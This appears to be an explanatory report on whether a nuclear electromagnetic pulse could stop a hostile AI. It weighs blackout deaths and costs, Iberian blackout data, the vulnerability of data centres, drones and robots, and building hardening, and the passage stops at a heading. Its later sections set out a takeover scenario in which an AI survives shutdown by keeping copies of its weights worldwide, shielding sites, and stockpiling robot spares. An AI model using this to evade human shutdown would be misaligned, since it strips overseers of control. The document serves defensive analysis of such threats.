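A blackout of a few hours mainly costs money, though it also kills some old or ill people. A blackout of several weeks could kill many more, because much of what people rely on in a short one runs out around the third day. The most quoted figure, that 90% of Americans would die, originated in a novel, and nobody has a credible estimate.

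Numbers for this kind of harm vary a lot in quality. Some are observed, meaning that somebody counted or measured something. Some are modelled, meaning that they come from a calculation with stated assumptions. Others are asserted, meaning that an official or expert gave them without publishing a calculation. The EMP Commission described in 2008 how each service depends on electricity, telephones and electronic controls. Its figures for how long American supplies would last are asserted, and they are nearly 20 years old:

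| Supply | How long it lasts (asserted) |
|---|---|
| Batteries at telephone exchanges | 4 to 8 hours |
| Generator fuel at telephone exchanges | Up to 72 hours |
| Drinks in shops, at normal demand | 1 to 3 days |
| Food in supermarkets | 1 to 3 days |
| Food in most homes | Several days to weeks |
| Food in regional warehouses | About a month |

### The first hours: emergency calls, hospitals and aircraft

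The pulse would harm a few people directly by disrupting the devices that keep them alive. Research for the Commission suggested that it could upset some heart pacemakers.

For most people, the first danger would be failing to reach help. In the Commission's tests, some computers of the type used in emergency call centres failed in fields of 3 to 6 kV/m (observed). An average place under a burst might receive about that much, even if the worst spot received 50 kV/m. Ambulances' mobile radios survived 50 kV/m, although many had to be switched off and on, and their defibrillators and patient monitors suffered no permanent failures at up to 70 kV/m (observed). These results are a rough guide because the engineers usually tested only one example of each model.

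Dispatchers can use note cards if their computers fail, but they still need the telephone network to receive calls. The Commission expected the surviving exchanges to lose many emergency calls at first, recover within several days, then fail again if their generators ran out of fuel (modelled). Americans were making more than 200 million emergency calls a year at the time (observed). The Commission extrapolated from a survey of call centres that about 5.5 million of these, or 15,000 a day, were for heart or breathing problems (modelled).

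Hospitals have their own generators, but people who use oxygen concentrators or respirators at home would quickly need another source of power. Many would have to go to hospital through streets with no working traffic lights. After several days, people who need dialysis would be in danger too. Hospitals would take in these extra patients while using up their generator fuel.

When the Commission wrote, more than 6,000 airliners carrying about 300,000 people were over the United States at the busiest time of day (observed). It could not rule out crashes, but thought the aircraft's lightning protection might keep them safe. From tests of similar equipment, it expected air traffic control computers to start failing at about 4 kV/m and to lose much of their function above 15 kV/m (modelled). Repairs would take from days to more than a month (asserted), because the aviation authority had too few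 staff and spares to fix everything at once.

### The first days: water and fuel

Most water supplies depend on electric pumps, though some towns get their water by gravity. Some of the largest treatment plants use about 100 megawatts, too much for backup generators to be practical. Montreal came close to losing its water in January 1998, when an ice storm cut power to two plants serving 1.5 million people. The city had four to eight hours of water left (observed). Officials considered evacuating the city, but the electricity company restored power in time.

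Sewage plants also need electricity. When Hurricane Floyd blacked out a pumping station in Baltimore in 1999, 24 million gallons of waste ran into the city's waterways (observed). A person with nothing to drink dies in about three or four days, but few people would be that far from a river or lake. Disease from drinking dirty water would probably be a bigger danger than thirst, especially if sewage was flowing into it.

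A pulse could also damage the electronics that run the pumps and valves. Utilities cut their staff as they automated, and the Commission doubted that they still had enough trained people to run the plants by hand for long. It admitted that engineers had done little analysis of how a pulse would affect water systems, so the claim about damage rests on tests of similar controllers elsewhere.

Everything running on a generator would soon need more diesel. Filling stations can't pump fuel without electricity, and the pipelines that supply them might stop. Natural gas could keep flowing for a while, because mechanical regulators would control the pressure. Former pipeline workers told the Commission that oil pipelines would have to shut down if their electronic controls failed, because a leak could cause a disastrous fire and the companies no longer employed enough people to run the pipelines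 by hand (asserted). Even after the short blackout of August 2003, some American companies had trouble getting diesel for their generators.

### The first weeks: food and money

Supermarkets would lose their chilled food first. Most would also struggle to sell the rest. After Hurricane Lili in 2002, 30 supermarkets in south Louisiana stayed shut because their electric tills would not work (observed). Regional warehouses hold much more food, but it all has to be delivered by truck, and some of it has to be kept cold.

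Starvation kills more slowly than thirst. Once the food at home had run out, a person with nothing to eat would be virtually incapacitated after two weeks and would usually die after one or two months. The country as a whole would have enough calories. The Commission counted more than 255 million tonnes of privately held grain (observed), or about 850 kg for each of 300 million people. At 0.6 kg a day, roughly 2,000 calories, that would last nearly four years. Most of it was presumably meant for animals or export, and somebody would have to transport and mill it. Whether people starved would depend mainly on how soon trucks and trains were running again.

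Bank records would probably survive on magnetic tape and at backup sites, but customers could not reach their money without power and telephones. The Commission's staff reviewed past disasters and found none in which banks had reopened during a blackout and done business by hand. The 2003 blackout began ten minutes after the financial markets closed and was largely over for the industry by the next morning, but banks still had to borrow $785 million from the Federal Reserve, 100 times the previous week's amount (observed).

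Long blackouts do not always lead to disorder. Police in New York made 3,776 arrests during the 1977 blackout, but only 250 to 300 arrests on the night of the 2003 blackout were related to it (observed). Auckland stayed calm through more than five weeks of power failure in 1998, but its water and sewage systems kept working, and people could see help arriving from the rest of New Zealand.

### Would 90% of Americans die?

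The claim that an electromagnetic pulse could kill 90% of Americans within a year goes back to a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 10 July 2008, published as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman from Maryland, described *One Second After*, a then-unpublished novel in which this happens after a nuclear pulse shuts down the country's infrastructure. He asked William Graham, the chairman of the EMP Commission, whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He said there was no experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure, but that about 30 million could probably survive in a basically rural economy.

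That figure is an expert's rough comparison with the past, and the Commission's own report suggests a different one. In 1900 the United States had about 76 million people, about 30 million of them living on farms, and it fed them all from nearly as much farmland as it has now, with almost no electricity. On that comparison, about a quarter of today's population could survive, which would still be a catastrophe. The comparison could be wrong in either direction. Farmers in 1900 had horses and skills that few people have now, but survivors today would have huge stocks of grain and many vehicles that still ran.

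Graham also agreed with Bartlett that most people would have to travel on foot unless they had a car with an old-fashioned ignition system. Most of the cars and trucks in the Commission's tests kept running, but Bartlett was imagining a much stronger pulse than the testers had used, so the results neither support nor refute his prediction.

Later witnesses repeated the number with more confidence. Pry (2014), who ran the campaigning group Task Force on National and Homeland Security, told a House subcommittee that a natural or nuclear pulse "could kill 9 of 10 Americans through starvation, disease, and societal collapse". According to Power Magazine, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee that there were two estimates of the death toll, two-thirds and 90%, and that the Commission's 2008 report dealt with the matter briefly. But that report's chapters on food, water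 and emergency services give neither figure. The Commission wrote that it had "no way of accurately estimating" the lives lost to failing emergency services.

The commissioners didn't all use the same number. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes one of them, Lowell Wood, as saying that the Commission had estimated "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more" if the power stayed off for over a year. Physics Today's *Conservative media sustain alarm about a possible electromagnetic pulse catastrophe* describes a newspaper opinion piece that relied on Pry's testimony. All of these are assertions rather than modelled estimates, which would need a map of who lost power, a forecast of when each service came back, and death rates for people without water, food or medicine. Nobody who gave the 90% figure published any of these.

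The claim also depends on the whole country losing its infrastructure for about a year, which is unlikely after a single burst. EPRI Journal's *From Doomsday to Reality* (2017) presented Pry's warning alongside EPRI's low estimate of transformer damage. An attack with dozens of weapons could do far more harm. It could plausibly kill millions of people, but nobody has modelled the deaths.

### What Spain and Portugal lost in ten hours

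The best recent evidence about large blackouts comes from Spain and Portugal, where the power failed at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected about 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. An expert panel blamed a combination of factors, including the grid's inability to control excess voltage (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026).

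Two groups have estimated deaths from the 2025 Iberian blackout by comparing recorded deaths with the number normally expected. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's routine monitoring system. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) covered both Spain and Portugal. The cost estimates for Spain come from the main business lobby, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), the government, quoted in Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025), and economists at CaixaBank Research.

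| Effect | Figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 10 hours; over 12 in parts of Spain | Observed |
| Reported deaths, both countries | 8 | Observed |
| Excess deaths in Spain over three days (García-García and colleagues) | 147 (range −35 to 330) | Modelled |
| Excess deaths in Spain over the two days after the blackout (Konstantinoudis and Riou) | 167 (range 28 to 300) | Modelled |
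| Cost to Spain, business lobby | €1.6 billion | Asserted |
| Cost to Spain, government's preliminary upper limit | €800 million | Asserted |
| Net cost to Spain over the quarter, CaixaBank Research | Under €400 million | Modelled |

The two estimates of deaths are close, but both ranges are wide and the first includes zero. Konstantinoudis and Riou found the increase mainly among women aged 85 and over, while García-García and colleagues found a clear increase among people aged 65 to 84. Portugal had no detectable increase. Spain probably had many more deaths than the eight first reported for the two countries, and most occurred after power was restored.

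CaixaBank's figure is probably the lowest because people could do some of their missed shopping later. Its economists estimated that the blackout cut the day's GDP by about 8% (modelled), but the whole quarter's by less than 0.1%. Some businesses took longer to recover. The lobby expected refineries to need a week or more to return to full operation, and the blackout damaged some industrial ovens.

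Multiplying these losses by the length of a longer blackout would underestimate the harm, because most of the supplies people depend on last more than ten hours. The second week without power would be far more dangerous than the first day.

### What a severe solar storm would cost

Cost estimates for longer blackouts come only from models. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a once-in-250-years solar storm would cost Virginia $230.6 million a day and put up to 535,000 people at risk of losing power. It also cites a national estimate of $1.81 billion a day, with 5.1 million people losing power. *A Comparative Multi-Hazard Risk Assessment of the US High-Voltage Transmission Network* (Bor, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) put the national cost of such a storm at $2.07 billion a day. The similar national figures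 only weakly confirm each other, because the same research group produced all three estimates with similar methods.

The researchers first estimate which transformers would overheat, then who would lose power, then how much each industry would lose as its suppliers and customers stopped work. They leave out voltage collapse, which is how Quebec's grid failed in 1989. A pulse would therefore probably cut power to more people than they estimate, even if it destroyed few transformers.

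Verma and colleagues also describe an earlier study that assumed a blackout and modelled American losses of $6.2 billion a day if 8% of the population lost power and $41.5 billion a day if 66% did. Bor and colleagues estimate $85.16 billion a day for an extreme case of freezing rain and wind affecting 237.4 million people, which they describe as an upper limit. That is about twice the $41.5 billion estimate for a roughly similar number of people, so even the daily cost of a very large blackout is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

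### Why a pulse would be harder to recover from

Engineers in Spain and Portugal were restarting a grid that was mostly undamaged, and they could draw power from France and Morocco. Similarly, Graham told the House Armed Services Committee that the 2003 blackout in North America damaged nothing in the power system, because the protective equipment had worked, and that power was back within two days. But a pulse could damage the protective equipment.

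The pulse could also damage things people need to make repairs, such as telephones, control computers and some of the crews' vehicles, which a solar storm would not damage. A water company might get its electricity back and then find that its pump controllers had failed. If the same pulse hit the factory that makes replacements, the company might wait a long time for them. None of the solar-storm models includes such damage, so their cost estimates are probably too low for a pulse that blacked out the same number of people for the same time.

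### One region with help, or a continent without it

A larger blackout affects more people and also takes longer to end. If power returns at a steady rate, the total economic loss is roughly

$$\text{total loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,L\,D$$

where $L$ is the loss on the first day and $D$ is the number of days until everyone has power again. Suppose that 8% of Americans lose power and recovery takes 10 days. At $6.2 billion a day, the loss is about $31 billion. If 66% lose power and recovery takes 90 days, at $41.5 billion a day, the loss is about $1.9 trillion. The second blackout affects about eight times as many people but costs 60 times as much. The daily losses are modelled and the recovery times are only assumptions, so these totals illustrate how cost grows and are not forecasts. They also put no price on deaths.

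Recovery would slow down partly because help has to come from outside. The Commission called this the "edge effect". Neighbouring places that still have power send in water, food and repair crews. For a circular blackout of radius $r$,

$$\frac{\text{length of edge}}{\text{area needing help}} = \frac{2\pi r}{\pi r^2} = \frac{2}{r}$$

A blackout with a radius of 1,000 km has a tenth as much border per square kilometre as one with a radius of 100 km. Relief depends on roads, stocks and organisation as well as distance, but as a blackout gets larger, the need for help grows faster than the border across which help can arrive.

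Even a small disaster can require a lot of outside help. Hurricane Andrew devastated 165 square miles of Florida in 1992, and relief workers distributed more than 200,000 gallons of water (observed). Other states sent so many transformers that the whole country was short of them for a year. If 50 million people in a blacked-out region each needed three litres of drinking water a day, they would need about 200 times the amount distributed after Andrew every day. The rest of the United States might supply part of it, but when the Commission wrote, the federal plan for a food shortage assumed a disaster affecting about 10,000 people.

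Bursts over all of North America would leave no undamaged part of the continent to send help, and people elsewhere would suffer too. The United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina supplied more than 80% of the world's net grain exports when the Commission wrote (observed), and most countries imported some of their food. Russia and Ukraine have since taken a larger share, but bursts over North America could still cause food shortages in countries the pulse never reached.

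## Would the pulse disable an AI's data centres, robots and drones?

A pulse would probably leave most of an AI's processors intact. It might still stop many data centres for days or weeks by cutting off their electricity or damaging their cooling controls, but the AI could restart afterwards or keep running on machines the pulse had not reached. Vermeer's first condition for using HEMP is that the pulse must damage or disrupt enough of the electronics the AI depends on, but he considers the real effect "likely unknowable" without setting off an actual burst.

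A burst might destroy the processors in a data centre below it, leave them intact but without power or cooling, or crash the servers, which would run again after a reset. Replacing destroyed processors could take years, but a site that has only lost its electricity can restart when the power returns.

### The building and the racks

Data centres provide some shielding by accident. CISA publishes rules of thumb for ordinary buildings, and estimates that the worst E1 surge on cables inside a building with no shielding would be about 20 kV. If the surge shrinks in proportion to the field, the 50 kV/m benchmark pulse would produce these levels indoors:

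| Building | Shielding | Field inside | Worst surge on an indoor cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0 dB | 50 kV/m | 20 kV |
| Masonry | 5 dB | 28 kV/m | 11 kV |
| Concrete, no windows | 10 dB | 16 kV/m | 6.3 kV |
| Metal siding, no windows | 20 dB | 5 kV/m | 2 kV |
| All metal, no windows | 30 dB | 1.6 kV/m | 0.6 kV |

Most large data centres have concrete or metal walls and few windows, so they belong in the lower rows. Vermeer also suspects that large computing sites are better shielded than most buildings. But their big air vents, loading doors and cable entries let some of the field in, so the figures for a sealed shell probably overstate the protection.

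In laboratory tests, a network switch froze at 2 to 2.5 kV and a PC's network ports at 4.5 to 5 kV. At the worst spot under a burst, surges on the most exposed cables in a concrete data centre might therefore crash some machines and ruin a few ports. At a site with only the average field of 5.2 kV/m, the worst surge in the same building would be about 660 volts, close to the 500 volts that CISA expects an ordinary data port to tolerate. CISA concludes that 10 to 20 dB of accidental shielding would probably prevent trouble, but it seems to assume a 4 kV surge, a fifth of its own worst case.

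A processor is harder for the pulse to reach than a network port. A 1 cm wire behind 20 dB of shielding picks up about 50 volts from the benchmark pulse. If the steel rack and the server's metal case remove another 20 dB, that leaves 5 volts, and the capacitors beside the processor would absorb much of such a short spike. Vermeer notes that the wave itself can upset a circuit whose clock runs at one of the pulse's frequencies. This probably matters little for modern processors, which run at a few gigahertz, well above the frequencies that carry most of E1's energy.

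Fibre-optic cables also help the AI, because glass does not pick up the pulse. Some of these cables contain metal armour or wires, so CISA recommends fibre without metal. Data centres use fibre for most of their longer high-speed links, but they still use copper for short connections within racks and often for the slower network that operators use to manage the machines.

Crashes would disrupt an AI in training more than one already in use. Training ties thousands of processors into a single job, so a few crashes can halt all of it until the operators restart from the last saved copy. A finished model can run as many copies on separate groups of servers, so if 5% of the groups crash, the other 95% keep working.

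Nobody seems to have published a pulse test of a modern AI server rack, so the case for expecting most processors to survive rests on what engineers know about walls, wires and older computers. From tests of similar equipment, the EMP Commission expected the computers in railway control centres to start malfunctioning at about 4 to 8 kV/m and to suffer damage from about 8 to 16 kV/m. Widespread crashes are therefore plausible. Damage would require a field stronger than the average under a burst, and a damaged computer may have lost only a port rather than its processor.

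### Power and cooling

The power supply is more exposed. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), electricity typically enters a large data centre through its main transformers, then passes through smaller substations and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) before reaching the servers. CISA puts the worst E1 surge on an overhead power line at about 300 kV. Burying the last stretch of cable reduces the surge by a factor of more than ten, and the transformers and surge arresters would stop part of the remainder.

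How much of the surge reaches the servers depends partly on the uninterruptible power supply (UPS). A "double-conversion" UPS continuously converts grid power from alternating current to direct current and back before it reaches the servers. A surge would hit the unit's electronics first, which protects the servers but could disable the UPS. Other units save energy by passing grid power straight through, and step in only a few milliseconds after they detect a problem. E1 is over within about a microsecond, long before such a unit could react.

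Servers typically drop out when the grid's voltage falls to between 50% and 70% of normal, so a data centre's uninterruptible power supply is designed to switch to stored energy before that happens. *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026) describes a fault on a single 230 kV line in the eastern United States in July 2024, after which about 1,500 megawatts of data centres switched to backup power at the same time. A pulse could trigger the same response across a much larger region, even in places where the grid stayed up. The switch would not stop the AI, because backup power keeps the servers running.

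Batteries inside the racks last only tens of seconds, so the generators have to start quickly. CISA warns against wiring a backup generator to the grid through an automatic transfer switch, because the long outside power line could carry in a surge that destroys the generator's electronics. Data centres generally need an automatic switch, since nobody could connect the generators by hand in time. Good surge protection on the line would prevent this damage, but protection designed only for lightning might not stop E1.

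Cooling might fail even if the generators worked. Much of the cooling equipment stands on the roof or beside the building, outside its accidental shielding. Electronic drives control the speed of many fans and pumps, and cables connect the drives to sensors and controllers. Metatech's pulses damaged both industrial controllers it tested, so the cooling equipment looks more likely to fail than the processors.

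A data centre without cooling heats up very quickly. Suppose a hall contains 10,000 cubic metres of air and its servers produce 10 megawatts of heat. Warming a cubic metre of air by one degree takes about 1.2 kilojoules, so if the air absorbed all the heat, its temperature would rise by

$$\frac{10{,}000\ \text{kJ/s}}{10{,}000 \times 1.2\ \text{kJ/°C}} \approx 0.8\ \text{°C per second}$$

Metal, concrete and any water in the pipes would slow the heating, but operators would still have only minutes to respond. Processors normally slow down or switch off before they overheat, so the usual result would be a shutdown. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report on threats to American AI infrastructure, warns that a cooling failure can also damage or destroy hardware.

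Some data centres also need a lot of water. The American Security Project says the larger ones use up to 5 million gallons a day, enough to fill more than 600 road tankers. Most of the water utilities that serve clusters of data centres are small and have few IT staff. If a utility's pumps stopped, a data centre that relied on evaporating water would have to shut down or run far fewer servers, however much diesel it had.

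Data centre operators duplicate power and cooling equipment so that one breakdown doesn't stop the site. A spare pump helps when the main one wears out, but the pulse would strike both at the same moment.

### Which result is most likely?

A data centre would most likely keep running after some resets and repairs if its local grid stayed up or recovered within two or three days. Many sites under a burst would be in this position, because the grid survived at several locations in EPRI's simulations and most of the exposed area would receive a fairly weak E1 field. A minority would stop running because the pulse had damaged a generator, a UPS or the cooling controls.

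Data centres generally have less than 72 hours of generator fuel. If the blackout outlasted it, most of those in the region would stop with their processors intact. A site with its own gas turbines might run longer, as natural gas could keep flowing for a while. Mass destruction of processors is the least likely result. It is most plausible at lightly built sites in the small area where the field is strongest, and a government that needed it to happen everywhere would be taking a very large risk.

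### Saved copies and small machines

Stopping the servers would not erase the AI. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training has set, and operators keep them in ordinary files on solid-state drives, hard disks or tape. The pulse's magnetic field is too weak to wipe a hard disk. At the benchmark field strength it is

$$B = \frac{E}{c} = \frac{50{,}000}{3\times10^{8}} \approx 0.00017\ \text{tesla}$$

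or roughly three times the Earth's own field. Wiping a modern hard disk takes a few tenths of a tesla, more than a thousand times as much. A surge could ruin the electronics of a drive in use, but an unplugged drive on a shelf has no cable to pick one up. Vermeer lists restoration from backups among the ways an AI might survive. The American Security Project describes how operators already place copies of important systems hundreds of miles apart so that they survive a regional disaster.

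The largest computing sites are a more promising target than the stored files. *EMT Modeling* puts the electricity use of the world's data centres in 2024 at about 415 terawatt-hours, an average of 47,000 megawatts. That July, a fault on one line caused data centres drawing 1,500 megawatts, about 3% of the world average, to switch to backup power. The computing that trains the most capable models is more concentrated than data centres as a whole, because a training run needs tens of thousands of processors with very fast connections between them. But the sites are spread over several continents, and American companies have built or planned large ones in Norway, Japan and the Gulf, so no single burst could reach them all.

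Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. The memory it needs is roughly

$$\text{memory in bytes} \approx \text{number of weights} \times \frac{\text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

Models are often compressed to four bits per weight. At that size, a model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 50 gigabytes, which a powerful desktop computer can hold, and one with 20 billion needs 10 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop. Developers have released many capable models as "open weights", meaning anyone can download and run them, so people have copies on private machines all over the world. The small models are less capable than the best ones, and large models run slowly on modest hardware.

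So a pulse could greatly reduce how much an AI can do without getting rid of it. If each eight-GPU server uses 15 kilowatts, including cooling, a region with 1,500 megawatts of such servers could run 100,000 copies of the trillion-weight model. Shutting down that region would stop those copies, which might matter a great deal if the AI were using them to run a cyberattack or design a weapon. But one surviving server in another country could still run the same model, and the AI could start more copies as soon as it gained access to more machines.

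The AI would have a harder time if it were too large for ordinary servers, or if its developers kept the only copies of its weights in one region. Vermeer assumes the AI has spread around the world or soon will, which makes the second possibility unlikely.

### Drones, robots and vehicles

Drones and robots have short wires and run on batteries, so they avoid the surges that long power lines carry. CISA considers small handheld electronics relatively immune to the pulse unless they have long antennas or power cords. But a drone has radio antennas, sensitive motion sensors and wires running to its motors, and outdoors it has no building to shield it.

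*Strong Electromagnetic Interference and Protection in UAVs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reviews tests of drones in strong fields. In the most relevant test, engineers exposed a fixed-wing drone to a simulated HEMP under flight conditions. Its onboard computer crashed at 7.5 kV/m, only slightly above the average field under a severe burst, and at higher fields the drone descended out of control. If this model was typical, many drones in the air could be at risk. Permanent damage took a much stronger field in another test, where repeated pulses of 140 kV/m burned out two amplifiers in a drone's radio receiver.

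In *Analysis of High-Power Electromagnetic Pulses Effect on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied why a pulse makes a drone fail. They tested a four-rotor drone 27 cm across, first measuring the disturbance on its motor wiring indoors and then exposing it to 55 kV/m outdoors while it hovered. The main problem was temporary. A drone's controller sets each motor's speed by switching a low-voltage signal on and off, and the pulse added enough noise to make "off" look like "on" or the reverse. The motors then received the wrong commands, although the electronics were mostly intact.

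Clip-on ferrite beads, a cheap form of protection, did not help. They weaken a surge that travels the same way along both wires of a pair, but the drone's asymmetric wiring produced a different voltage on each wire. Shielding the drone's whole body worked, which supports Vermeer's suggestion that shielded robots might be largely unaffected.

These results may overstate the danger that one HEMP burst poses to very small drones. The pulse in Lee and colleagues' indoor tests stayed above half its peak for 120 nanoseconds, about five times as long as the benchmark E1. A wire also picks up most energy at the frequency whose half-wavelength matches its length. For the 27 cm drone, that is

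$$f = \frac{c}{2l} = \frac{3\times10^{8}}{2 \times 0.27} \approx 556\ \text{MHz}$$

E1 takes about 2.5 nanoseconds to rise, so it contains relatively little energy above about 140 MHz, the frequency at which wiring about a metre long resonates. A larger drone or a human-sized robot might therefore pick up more of its energy than a toy quadcopter. No published test seems to have compared them directly.

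Pulses can also disrupt a drone through its sensors. *Experimental Study on the Coupling Mechanism of Sensors* describes tests by G. Lubkowski in which pulses disturbed a drone's accelerometer, making its motors rapidly speed up and slow down. Factory robots depend on motor controllers similar to a drone's, but the evidence for them is less direct. *Characterisation and Modelling of Ultrashort Laser-Driven Electromagnetic Pulses* describes a laser laboratory where pulses from the experiments drove up to 6 amperes through the wires of a motor controller designed to supply less than 1.2. The controller froze and needed a hard reset after every shot, and a few shots could damage it. A laser's pulse differs from E1, but it caused the same kind of failure that Lee and colleagues found in their drone.

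Larger vehicles have given mixed results. Most cars kept running in the EMP Commission's tests, but in the 1980s Swiss engineers repeatedly burned out control electronics deep inside an 80-ton electric locomotive with fields of no more than 25 kV/m. It is therefore risky to assume from the car tests that a large metal machine would survive.

A temporary failure may crash a drone in flight before its computer can restart, while a robot on the ground may only stand still. Machines that were switched off or parked in a metal building would mostly survive, so an AI with enough warning could save much of its fleet. Robots that depend on a model in a distant data centre would become useless when the connection failed, even if the pulse did not affect them directly.

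### Can anyone know in advance?

Vermeer doubts the first condition because so many things vary between one server and the next, such as the surrounding walls and the direction of a cable. He is right that no calculation can account for all these differences across a whole country.

Engineers could test many parts of a data centre separately. They could put a modern server rack in a pulse simulator, inject surges into the controls of a cooling plant, and measure how much of a radio signal gets through the building's walls. CISA points to an international standard with simple methods for that last measurement. A few months of such work could show whether destroying processors is a realistic aim. But no laboratory can test how thousands of data centres would respond while the grid, the telephone network and the water supply were all failing.

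The opposing view is that whether the pulse damages an AI's equipment matters little, because an AI without electricity or communications can't do anything. Vermeer partly agrees. He thinks a pulse might disrupt the power grid effectively even if it left the computers unharmed. Communications could fail too, because long-distance fibre depends on powered equipment along the route. Even if a data centre had its own generators, an AI inside it with no outside connection could not direct robots or copy itself to another site.

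This is a better argument for the pulse than the hope of burning out chips, but it would work only if the grid collapsed over every region that mattered and stayed down for longer than the data centres' fuel lasted. The AI would also need to have no working copy outside the blackout. A data centre with full fuel tanks would keep running for days after most of the homes around it had lost power.

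## Which side would recover first, and could either prepare?

A pulse could shut down most of a hostile AI's data centres and still leave the people who fired it worse off if they recovered more slowly than the AI. Under Vermeer's third condition, the attack must do more harm to the AI's ability to achieve its objectives than to humanity's efforts to survive. He adds that people would have to know this in advance and still be able to respond to whatever the AI did next. To respond, they would want many of the computers, telephones and power stations that the pulse had just struck.

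The condition is about relative strength. Suppose each side starts with 100 units of whatever it needs to fight. If the pulse removes 60% of the AI's units and 90% of the defenders', the AI then outmatches the defenders by 40 to 10.

An AI that has been stopped but not destroyed can start again, so the pause helps the defenders only if they use it to do something lasting, such as removing the drives that hold the AI's weights. They would have to do that during their own blackout.

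### An AI that still needs people

AI systems now run in data centres where people repair the machines and deliver the fuel. Suppose a pulse blacks out a region for 14 days, and a data centre there survives with three days of generator fuel. The AI loses 11 days of computing there, while most nearby homes, which have no generator, lose power for all 14. If the authorities had instead disconnected the data centre and blocked its fuel deliveries, it would have stopped after the same three days and stayed off for as long as they chose, and the homes would have kept their power. Vermeer likewise thinks cutting the power to a cluster of data centres, or to a region, would probably be better wherever people can identify the targets.

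The pulse's advantage is that it can shut down a data centre before anyone has found it or persuaded its owner to cooperate. But the site would restart when the power came back, so someone would still have to do both soon after the pulse. The defenders could reconnect data centres last, but that would require control of the grid, which would have let them disconnect the data centres without a pulse.

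The AI also depends on people to make its chips, but this would take years to matter. If 5% of its servers broke each year and nobody replaced them, half would still be working after

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.95} \approx 13.5 \text{ years}$$

Electricity and cooling are the dependencies that could stop it within days, and the defenders can attack both without a nuclear weapon.

### An AI that can look after itself

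Vermeer says that if the AI has its own protected power supplies, robots that can maintain them, and copies of itself in several places, it would be "extremely counterproductive" for people to cripple the infrastructure they needed to fight it.

Suppose the AI runs 100 sites, each with its own power, and has shielded 20 of them. The pulse stops the other 80. If the robots at each shielded site can get one stopped site working every four days, all 80 will be running again after 16 days. The EMP Commission thought that people would need weeks to months at best to restore power after a very large blackout. The AI would probably recover first, and during those 16 days its 20 shielded sites would face opponents with little electricity and few working telephones.

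*AI Takeover Failsafes*, a personal web page listing ways to stop a hostile AI, treats the point when robots can maintain energy supplies as the most important threshold. After that, people can no longer stop the AI by shutting down the grid. The page puts this 10 to 20 years away but gives no calculation, so the estimate deserves little weight. Shutting down the grid might also stop working sooner if an AI used payment or threats to get people to do the maintenance.

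### Could the pulse help in a case between these two?

The best candidate is an AI with its own power stations, many unshielded robots to run them, and few spare parts. Cutting the grid's power would not stop it, but losing its robots might. Suppose it has $N$ robots and $S$ protected spares, and needs at least $M$ working robots to keep its power and cooling going. If the pulse permanently damages a fraction $d$ of the robots, the AI falls below its minimum when

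$$N(1-d) + S < M$$

With 10,000 robots, 500 spares and a minimum of 4,000, the pulse would have to ruin more than 65% of the robots.

Robots that only need a restart would not count towards that figure for long. If all but 100 of the 10,000 froze, and each working robot could restart ten others a day, 1,100 would be working after one day and the whole fleet before the end of the second. The published drone tests found mostly temporary failures like these, so permanent damage to two-thirds of a fleet looks unlikely, though nobody seems to have tested the kind of robot that could run a power station.

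The defenders would have one advantage: their workers are people, whom the pulse does not harm. A technician could still open a valve by hand while the AI's robots stood idle. That advantage would shrink as food and water ran short.

The pulse might help if it permanently damaged most of the robots, the AI had few spares, and people could reach its power stations before it rebuilt the fleet. I would be surprised if a government could confirm all of this in advance, and the opportunity might not last.

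 By storing 3,000 spares instead of 500, the AI would raise the share of robots the pulse had to ruin from 65% to 90%.

### How to protect a building

Hardening usually starts with a closed metal box around the equipment. WBDG, an online guide to US government building design, recommends steel plates with continuous welds, because even a pinhole lets in some of the higher frequencies. The American military standard for fixed command and communications sites, *MIL-STD-188-125-1* (1998), requires at least 80 dB of shielding. That reduces the field 10,000-fold, from the 50 kV/m benchmark to 5 V/m, and a 1 cm wire inside then picks up 0.05 V.

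People, air and cables still have to get in. Each needs its own kind of opening:

- **Air** passes through bundles of narrow metal tubes. A radio wave cannot travel far down a tube much narrower than half its wavelength. For a square tube of width $a$, the lowest frequency that gets through is $f = c/2a$, which is 15 GHz for a 1 cm tube. E1 has almost no energy at such high frequencies.
- **Data** can enter on glass fibre through a similar tube. A copper wire in the same tube would carry the surge inside.
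- **People** use two doors with a short passage between them, so that one is always shut. Springy metal strips close the gap around each door.
- **Electricity** comes in through surge arresters, which divert most of a surge to earth, and filters, which block the fast remainder but let ordinary mains current through.

E3 is too slow for those filters to stop. Engineers can block it with capacitors on the line, or with a transformer wired to keep the building's earth connection separate from the grid's.

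The Whole Building Design Guide notes that a backup is useful only if it is at least as well protected as the equipment it replaces, so owners should keep spare parts in shielded storage or far away. Shielding also weakens over time as steel rusts, door contacts bend and workers drill through shielded walls. Designers often add 20 to 40 dB of extra shielding to allow for this.

Few organisations need all of it. CISA sets out four levels of protection, according to how long an interruption the owner can accept:

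| Level | Acceptable outage | Main measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Longer than hours | Unplug spares and wrap them in foil; fit lightning-rated surge protectors; store a week of fuel, food and water | Lowest |
| 2 | Hours | Add surge protectors rated for EMP, better battery units and metal-free fibre | Not stated as a percentage |
| 3 | Minutes | Add at least 30 dB of shielding, international civilian standards and 30 days of fuel and supplies | Far less than 1% of the system's cost at many sites |
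| 4 | Seconds | Add at least 80 dB of shielding and follow military standards | 1% to 5% of a new system's cost |

### What protection costs

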